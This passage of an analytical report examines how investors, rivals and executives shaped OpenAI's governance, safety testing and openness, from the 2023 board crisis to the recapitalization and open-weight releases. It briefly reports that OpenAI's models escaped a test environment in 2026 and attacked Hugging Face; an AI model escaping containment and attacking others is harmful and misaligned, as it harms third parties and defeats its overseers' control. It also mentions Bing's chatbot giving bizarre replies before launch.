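The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), published on Tuesday, reported that the board was still holding out and was prepared to find out whether the staff would really quit. That day Altman was discussing new directors with Microsoft by text message. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. GeekWire reported that he later testified he had objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury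 secretary Larry Summers. Smith thought Summers was too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?"

Late that night (already Wednesday, November 22, on the East Coast), OpenAI announced that Altman would return under those three directors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon set to proceed again.

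Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion of new directors and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions.

### Why legal control was not enough

No investor had a legal right to reverse the dismissal, and no court overturned it. The directors could choose the chief executive but could not make anyone stay and work for that person.

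Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more believable. Employees who resign from a start-up usually lose their unvested shares, and the pending sale had just put a high price on those shares. If Microsoft made up the loss, they could leave without losing much money. Microsoft also had the computers and access to much of OpenAI's technology. Nadella once told an interviewer that "we are below them, above them and around them." When Musk's lawyer asked him about this at the trial, Nadella answered that he had been talking about technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

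If the directors had held firm and the staff had left as they threatened, OpenAI would have had almost nobody to carry out its mission. Most of its researchers might have gone to Microsoft, whose directors have no duty to put that mission first. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, much like the managers in Weiss's example.

The board also made mistakes. According to OpenAI's summary of a review it hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct, the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. Nadella said he never got a specific reason for the dismissal beyond the public statement, and called the board's handling of it "amateur city." Employees might have been more patient if the board had explained itself and had already chosen a successor they trusted.

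OpenAI told the attorney general in a letter that there is "zero support" for the claim that its employees backed Altman for the money. But those loyal to him and those who wanted to sell their shares both had reason to sign the staff letter supporting him, so the number of signatures can't show whether money motivated them.

Investors got the result they wanted, but this was not an investor override. Microsoft's veto did not cover the choice of a chief executive, and its job offers, like the staff's threat to resign, carried no right to control the decision. The board was also not deciding whether to test, publish or release a particular model.

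### Was the dispute about safety?

Witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, which ended in a verdict for Altman's side (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), mostly linked Altman's dismissal to his conduct, whereas a common account is that cautious directors wanted to slow the company down. Toner said there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the court that he was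 honest and trustworthy.

WilmerHale's review similarly found a breakdown in trust, and it found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI stood to benefit from that finding, but Toner, who had no reason to protect the company, also gave honesty and oversight as the main issues.

Still, some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. McCauley and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors," but that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Whatever their formal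 powers, directors can't judge whether a model is ready if they can't rely on the chief executive's account of its safety review.

So the rival reading is probably right about why the board acted, but the outcome still matters for safety. A board may have to threaten to dismiss a chief executive to stop an unsafe release over his objections. After November 2023, people at OpenAI knew that such a threat might end with the chief executive reinstated and most of the board replaced.

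The new directors also had different backgrounds. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested came from AI safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had been worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience." OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI safety, to its board.

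### Money that depended on a new structure

Investors' contracts became more important in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to news reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI did not give that deadline but confirmed that the money it had raised in recent rounds was "conditioned on near-term structure changes." It also said that many other investors had declined to take part because the capped-profit structure did not offer them ordinary shares.

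On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to replace the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company but would no longer control it.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set its own condition three months later. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an investment in two payments, part of which SoftBank would pass on to other investors. The size of the second payment depended on whether OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances by early 2026.

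| | If OpenAI recapitalized in time | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| First payment, April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second payment, December 2025 | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits. At OpenAI, investors and employees were paid up to their caps, and the nonprofit received what was left. SoftBank's published condition was therefore about how profits were divided. It did not mention who should appoint the directors, even though OpenAI was then planning to end the nonprofit's control.

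In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, after talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked it. The nonprofit would keep the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time. The company would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell itself.

This might have put the money at risk. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, a newsletter article published that day, asked whether OpenAI now owed investors $26.6 billion. But SoftBank completed its share of the second payment on December 26, 2025, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors contributed $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion, slightly more than planned. The full contract may contain terms that SoftBank did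 not publish, but the payment shows that it was willing to invest under continued nonprofit control.

It is harder to say how much the funding conditions caused the restructuring. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI wrote that its board had been considering a new structure for a year, so the discussions began before the October 2024 round. OpenAI also cited competition as a reason, noting that Google had committed $75 billion to AI and that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025. OpenAI was trying to persuade a regulator that it had to restructure, so it had reason to stress what investors required. The board might well have removed the caps without the funding conditions, but after March 2025 keeping them would have cost the company as much as $20 billion.

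### Microsoft's price

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's permission to convert to a public benefit corporation. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the conversion. SoftBank's deadline gave Microsoft more leverage, because a long delay could cost OpenAI billions of dollars.

The two companies first had to agree on what share Microsoft should get in exchange for its capped claim. Morgan Stanley, Microsoft's bank, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The lower estimate would tend to help Microsoft, since a claim worth a fixed sum converts into a larger percentage of a company with a lower valuation. In September 2025 the companies settled on 32.5%, which fell to about 27% once SoftBank's investment was counted.

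Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The caps on Microsoft's returns disappeared.

Microsoft also removed a threat to its access to OpenAI's technology. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the new terms, an independent panel must decide whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology through 2032 whatever the panel decides.

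This change reduced the nonprofit's power as well as its money. The old clause had let directors with a duty to the mission keep the most powerful models from a commercial partner. It was one of the few powers they could have used against Microsoft without the staff's support, though they might never have used it, and declaring AGI would have been an odd way to deal with an unsafe model.

### What investors won and what the nonprofit kept

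The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. SoftBank owned about 11% after its December payment.

The Foundation exchanged its right to everything above the caps for a fixed percentage. In the earlier example, it would receive 26% of $50 million, or $13 million, compared with nothing under either cap. But it would receive only $1.3 billion of $5 billion, compared with $4 billion under the higher cap and $4.9 billion under the lower one. So the Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, but worse if it is as successful as its founders hoped. The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if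 the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it received. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. The nonprofit may have accepted too low a price even though it is extremely rich.

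Investors did not win the right to appoint the directors. The Foundation is a minority shareholder but has special power over the board, which GeekWire overlooks when it describes OpenAI as a company the Foundation "had once controlled." An agreement with California's attorney general treats the nonprofit as keeping control. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can require safeguards or halt a release.

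Most of the people who exercise that control also sit on the company's board. As of May 2026, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but to do so most of its own directors would have to remove themselves from the company's board.

The removal of the profit caps is the episode in OpenAI's history most clearly linked to investors' contracts. OpenAI had promised in 2019 that returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. SoftBank made $20 billion conditional on a change in how profits were divided, and OpenAI made the change before the deadline. This decision was about money, though, and neither SoftBank's announcement nor OpenAI's letter shows that investors required shorter testing, an earlier release or less openness.

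Removing the cap could still affect such decisions later. Without it, investors keep gaining from profits beyond their old limits. But Weiss argues that capped investors have less reason to wait for safety measures to pay off. Most of OpenAI's investors were probably far from their limits in 2025, so neither effect may have been large yet.

### The planned share listing

In June 2026, OpenAI, which investors then valued at $852 billion, announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. It had not decided when to list and said "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026).

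SoftBank's agreement provided for preferred shares with a liquidation preference. If OpenAI went public, these shares would automatically become common stock and lose that protection. Going public would also lower the stake that OpenAI's shareholders need to sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission, from about $17 billion to $2 million.

OpenAI has meanwhile reduced Microsoft's leverage. In spring 2026, the two companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft are now reportedly capped at $38 billion.

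Nothing public so far indicates that the listing has reopened the question of who appoints the directors, but the filing is confidential, so outsiders cannot see what rights OpenAI intends to offer. Public investors may pay less for shares that give them no say over the board, which would give OpenAI and its existing shareholders a reason to weaken the Foundation's powers. However, SoftBank decided to invest tens of billions of dollars despite those powers, which suggests that the discount need not be large.

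## Did commercial deadlines change how AI models were tested and released?

Since 2022, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have each given users access to an AI model with less review, less testing time or less public documentation than they had led people to expect. An investor made the decision in only one case, Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. In the others, executives set the schedule, often with a competitor in mind, and any link to investors is an inference.

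### Microsoft's test in India

By 2022 Microsoft was both OpenAI's main investor and a licensee of its technology, and the two companies had agreed to review powerful models together before release. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Microsoft said this process began in 2021 and described a joint Deployment Safety Board. The board was supposed to review any model whose capabilities crossed agreed thresholds before its first release or its use in another product.

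In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, later told the New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

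In 2024, Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used an OpenAI model. He also said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says that Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in India. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

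Shaw's mention of a predecessor leaves some doubt about how formal the joint review was in 2022. But if the New Yorker is right, Microsoft went ahead even though it knew its partner objected.

This case comes closest to an investor override. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a review, but the model reached the public before the review took place. Microsoft had a contractual right to use the technology, though it isn't clear whether the license allowed it to skip the board's review or whether it broke the agreement. Microsoft was also acting as a distributor that wanted a better search engine, and a customer with the same license but no stake in OpenAI could have done the same.

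Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered Microsoft's troublesome Bing chatbot months before its public launch in February 2023. That test should have served as a warning. After the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses from the early model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

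### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for serious dangers, such as the ability to help users build biological weapons. It then formed a Preparedness team to measure catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of the team's procedures.

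OpenAI's leaders chose a launch date in May and invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The testers then had to fit their evaluations into one week. "We basically failed at the process," one insider told the Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal republished.

A member of the Preparedness team defended the process. He had expected time to be short, and in April he agreed on a fallback plan with executives including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time.

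He said one week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

In both accounts, the release date came first and the tests were made to fit it. The fallback plan was a safeguard because it let OpenAI keep its date without releasing a model that had failed. But it could work only if a week was long enough to find a problem and the advisers had time to recognize it.

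Nobody the Post quoted mentioned a demand from investors. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition with Google seems a more likely motive.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

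In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to 20%. Executives also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

The promise was vague about timing. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it would have owed the team 20 units over four years. It could have provided 5 units a year, but one source told Kahn that the wording also allowed 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The New Yorker later found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew. That could fit the loosest reading of the promise, but OpenAI closed the team long before any large final installment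 was due.

Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered that they wanted to emphasize testing models under development more than theoretical methods for controlling future ones. OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so researchers to other parts of the company. Holmes reported that OpenAI said it had made them part of its broader research arm rather than keep them isolated. The new emphasis may have reflected a sincere judgment about research, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised the computing power.

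Kahn's sources blamed executives, not investors, for refusing the team's requests for chips. Five said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the five are right, Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his staff may have hurt the team indirectly by helping Altman keep his job, which led to Sutskever being sidelined.

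More safety staff left that summer. Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

Employees had a financial reason not to talk about any of this. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause. Several people who spoke to Kahn stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their shares, so the public record of these years is probably incomplete.

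### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4. Eight people familiar with the matter also told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the new schedule "reckless."

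OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster, which could account for part of the change. GPT-4 was also a large step beyond earlier models, while many later releases were updates of systems OpenAI had already examined and may have needed less time to test. But automation wouldn't explain why testers thought they had too little time to do the work well.

City AM and other outlets attributed the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. SoftBank had just agreed to invest in OpenAI, but the published condition on that funding did not include release dates.

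Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on March 25, 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. The delay in publishing kept outsiders from checking Google's safety work while people were using the model, but it doesn't show that Google skipped any tests.

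### OpenAI's rival-release clause

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

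Before making an adjustment, OpenAI requires itself to confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI may prevent little harm by withholding a dangerous ability that anyone can already get from a rival's model. Hart and Zingales left open whether that makes the harm acceptable, and OpenAI's position is that it does, with qualifications.

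But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, when it may be losing customers to the rival. A second unsafe model can also add to the danger, because it gives malicious users another system to try when the first one refuses them. And if several developers adopt similar clauses, a lapse by the least careful one could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

The clause is the clearest written evidence that competition can weaken a developer's safeguards. OpenAI cited rivals as the reason for it and did not cite investors. The clause changed OpenAI's policy but not how it treated any particular model, and OpenAI does not appear to have invoked it so far.

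### Safety staff and disclosure in 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness safety team at the end of July. OpenAI had described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

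OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. It says that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that different senior staff are responsible for different risks. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together, which matters if a model combines several dangerous abilities. But specialists who work alongside the people building a model may notice problems sooner.

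*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, counts Preparedness as the fourth safety team OpenAI has dissolved in about two years, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. It places the breakup of Preparedness just before the Hugging Face attack, but according to the Financial Times's dates, the attack came first, so the breakup can't have caused it.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. It said an internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, and denied retaliating against them. The researchers dispute this account and warn that colleagues may now hesitate to raise concerns or work with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Neither side has blamed investors for the firings.

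Disclosure has improved in some respects. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported several other safety incidents and asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have called for outside safety checks, though IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) notes that they are also developing their own private oversight systems.

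It is harder to tell whether testers now get more time, because there seems to be no public figure for 2026 to compare with the six months for GPT-4 or the few days reported in 2025. Containing models during tests is now also a concern, since the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

### Investors, rivals or managers?

The table applies the four conditions for an investor override to each decision.

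| Decision | Earlier promise or policy? | Relevant investor right? | Testing, release or publication changed? | Link to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Yes | Microsoft's license | Yes | Documented, but Microsoft acted as a distributor |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Yes | None known | Yes, less time | Inferred |
| Superalignment computing, 2023–24 | Yes | None known | Only indirectly, through less research | Inferred |
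| Shorter tests at OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, but no set testing time | None known | Yes | Inferred |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report, 2025 | Yes | None known | Yes, late publication | Inferred |
| Rival-release clause, 2025 | Yes | None known | Not yet | None; OpenAI cited rivals |
| Preparedness team, 2026 | Yes | None known | Not shown | Inferred from the planned listing |

Competition explains the events of 2025 better than investor pressure does. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes in its publicly traded parent company. Outside shareholders could not have dismissed either company's board, yet both companies moved faster in spring 2025 than their critics thought safe. In February 2026, Anthropic, which has a third kind of structure, dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

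Executives still have a choice when they face competition. Google could have delayed Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks or finished its model card sooner, and OpenAI could have planned the GPT-4o party for after the tests. Ambition is hard to separate from competitive pressure, because an executive who wants to be first will say that almost any delay helps a rival.

Investors may also influence a launch date without asking for one. Murati said that in 2022 OpenAI had to meet a revenue goal to keep its funding. A company in that position needs products to sell, so its executives may set a launch date that leaves too little time for testing. There is public evidence of GPT-4o's launch date and shortened tests, but none that a funding target caused them.

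## When did money turn open developers secretive?

Money can make a developer more secretive when a funder holds contract rights that keep the company from publishing a model, or when the company decides it can't afford to give the model away. Both happened at OpenAI, whose research director had also made a safety argument for secrecy three years before it took any investors' money. At other developers, the need for revenue explains most of the decline in openness, though some have kept publishing after selling shares to the public.

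### What developers can publish or withhold

A developer can publish its training code, its training data, the finished model's weights, and papers explaining its methods. The weights matter most to users, because anyone with suitable computers can use them to run and modify the model. Developers that publish weights often withhold the training data, so outsiders can use the model but can't rebuild it or check what it was trained on.

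Secrecy protects profit because a rival that gets a model's weights for free doesn't have to recover the cost of training it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train a model, and each batch of answers costs $1 in computing power. The developer might charge $3 a batch to earn back its investment. If it publishes the weights, a cloud company could sell the same answers for $1.20 and still make money.

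Secrecy can also protect the public, because a developer can cut off a harmful user of a closed model but cannot recall weights it has published. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines, and added that people with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards.

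Openness can be good for business too. It helps with recruiting, lets the developer use tools that outside programmers build, and can hurt competitors. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email reproduced in Willison, 2026). A decision to publish or withhold therefore doesn't prove whether a developer was motivated by public spirit or greed.

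### OpenAI's founding promise

When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It did not promise to publish every model, and did not mention weights.

About three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, argued in an email that this openness should have a limit. He was writing about a "hard takeoff," in which an AI system's abilities grow extremely fast. If a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought OpenAI did not have to share the science. Elon Musk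 replied "Yup" to the email, which Internal Tech Emails has posted.

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in response to Musk's lawsuit. The main text of its post ends the quotation just before Sutskever's less flattering remark, included by VentureBeat, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes."

The email is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent safety as an excuse after it found investors. But the email was private, so people who joined or gave money because of the founding announcement could not have known that OpenAI's leaders already expected to publish less.

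Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million, claimed in court that he had donated on the condition that it remain a nonprofit and be open source. The judge thought the evidence was unclear but refused to throw out the claim that OpenAI had broken its promise to operate as a charitable trust (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer said there was no record of anyone promising Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jury didn't settle the matter because it found that Musk had sued too late (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

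### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI first held back a language model for safety reasons in 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for phishing emails, spam or fake news. It released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. Some researchers objected, and The Gradient's essay *OpenAI* urged the company to publish the model. After seeing no significant misuse, OpenAI released the full weights in November 2019.

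By then OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company and accepted Microsoft's first $1 billion. So taking an investor's money did not by itself stop OpenAI from publishing its most powerful language model.

OpenAI treated GPT-3 differently. In June 2020 it began to offer the model only through an API, a service that lets customers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get back its response. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights:

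1. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large and expensive to run that few outsiders could have used the weights.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

The third reason was serious, because OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live and had no comparable check on GPT-2. GPT-3 was also much more capable, so the lack of misuse of GPT-2 was only weak reassurance. The second reason explains why publication would have helped few people, but it is hardly an argument against publishing. Revenue, which OpenAI put first, was the new consideration.

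Microsoft may have encouraged this change. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft's board had approved an initial investment of $2 billion, but that Microsoft put in only half, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize." If the lawyers are right, Microsoft used OpenAI's shortage of money much as the investors Weiss describes do when they provide funding in stages. But pressure to sell something doesn't amount to a demand to keep the weights secret, and no public document shows Microsoft making that demand in 2020.

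### Microsoft's exclusive license

The demand would soon have made commercial sense. On September 22, 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3" for use in its own products. OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusive" in its announcement that day and assured API customers they would keep their access. Microsoft's exclusive rights must therefore have covered more than use of the model, most likely its underlying code and weights.

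Musk tweeted that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open." Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had anticipated this criticism in 2018. When he learned that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm, he wondered whether its big donors knew. In an email quoted by GeekWire, he wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back."

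Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3 probably wasn't the original reason OpenAI withheld the model's weights, because OpenAI had made that decision three months before it announced the license. However, the two companies may already have been negotiating in June, and Microsoft had held some commercial rights since 2019. The license made the decision harder to reverse, because publishing the weights would have given Microsoft's competitors free access to what Microsoft had paid to have exclusively.

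According to Musk's lawyers, whose account Heath excerpts, Microsoft's rights then grew with each investment. The 2019 license covered a single model. In 2021 Microsoft gained the right to commercialize any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, and in 2023 its rights expanded to all of OpenAI's intellectual property from before or during the agreement. Both later deals excluded artificial general intelligence. So by 2023, almost anything OpenAI published could have reduced the value of rights Microsoft had paid for.

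These rights did not prevent every release of open weights. OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, its speech-to-text model, in September 2022, after the second of these deals. Either the contract allowed it or Microsoft didn't object. Whisper was much less important to either company's business than the GPT models.

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI became secretive about the science as well. It had disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, design, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety. Microsoft's license might explain why OpenAI didn't publish the weights. It explains less well why OpenAI withheld basic facts about the design, since OpenAI had disclosed such facts about GPT-3 before licensing that model to Microsoft. Competition had since intensified, and rivals could have learned from each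 of the missing details.

### Did Microsoft limit open weights?

OpenAI did not carry out Altman's 2022 plan for an open model. Its leaders disagreed about how to approach it, according to text messages from that year. Sutskever feared that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not doing enough "to really hurt stability," meaning Stability AI. Mira Murati wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, but objected to rushing out a model in a couple of weeks just because Stability was about to publish a similar one. That disagreement might have been enough to stall the plan. OpenAI was also negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft at the time, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft blocked the release.

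OpenAI eventually changed its position because of a competitor, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had released a powerful open-weight model. In January 2025, after that release, Altman admitted that OpenAI's lead had shrunk and that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, according to Fortune (2025). That August, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Fortune (2025) described the release as a response to growing open-source competition and reported that OpenAI had declined to test the models against Chinese ones.

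Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing, began offering OpenAI's new models right away. It had never been able to sell an OpenAI model before. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that Microsoft's exclusive agreements with OpenAI did not cover the models because they were open source, and that Microsoft had approved of the approach.

Twelve weeks later the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) listed among the changes that it "is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria." The word "now" implies that OpenAI had not been free to do so before, even though it had just released two such models.

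OpenAI may have needed Microsoft's permission and received it in August, which would fit the spokesperson's remark about approval. Or the old contract may have been unclear about open weights, and the new clause settled the question. The companies have not published the earlier wording. Under the old contract, OpenAI probably could not publish whatever weights it chose without at least risking a dispute with Microsoft.

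The new clause gives OpenAI only limited freedom, because a model still has to meet criteria that are not public either. The criteria probably cap how capable an open model can be. A cap would protect Microsoft from competing with free copies of the best models it sells, and it could also keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

The criteria may still apply, because OpenAI (2026) did not mention open weights when it announced the looser terms of April 2026. But Microsoft has less reason to insist on the criteria now that its license is no longer exclusive.

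Microsoft's terms are the best evidence that an investor's contract limited a developer's openness. OpenAI had said it preferred to share its work, and Microsoft apparently had a right that restricted such sharing. But nobody has identified a model that OpenAI wanted to publish and withheld because of that right. In the clearest case on record, OpenAI may have asked Microsoft for permission to release gpt-oss, and Microsoft approved.

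### Mistral and Stability AI

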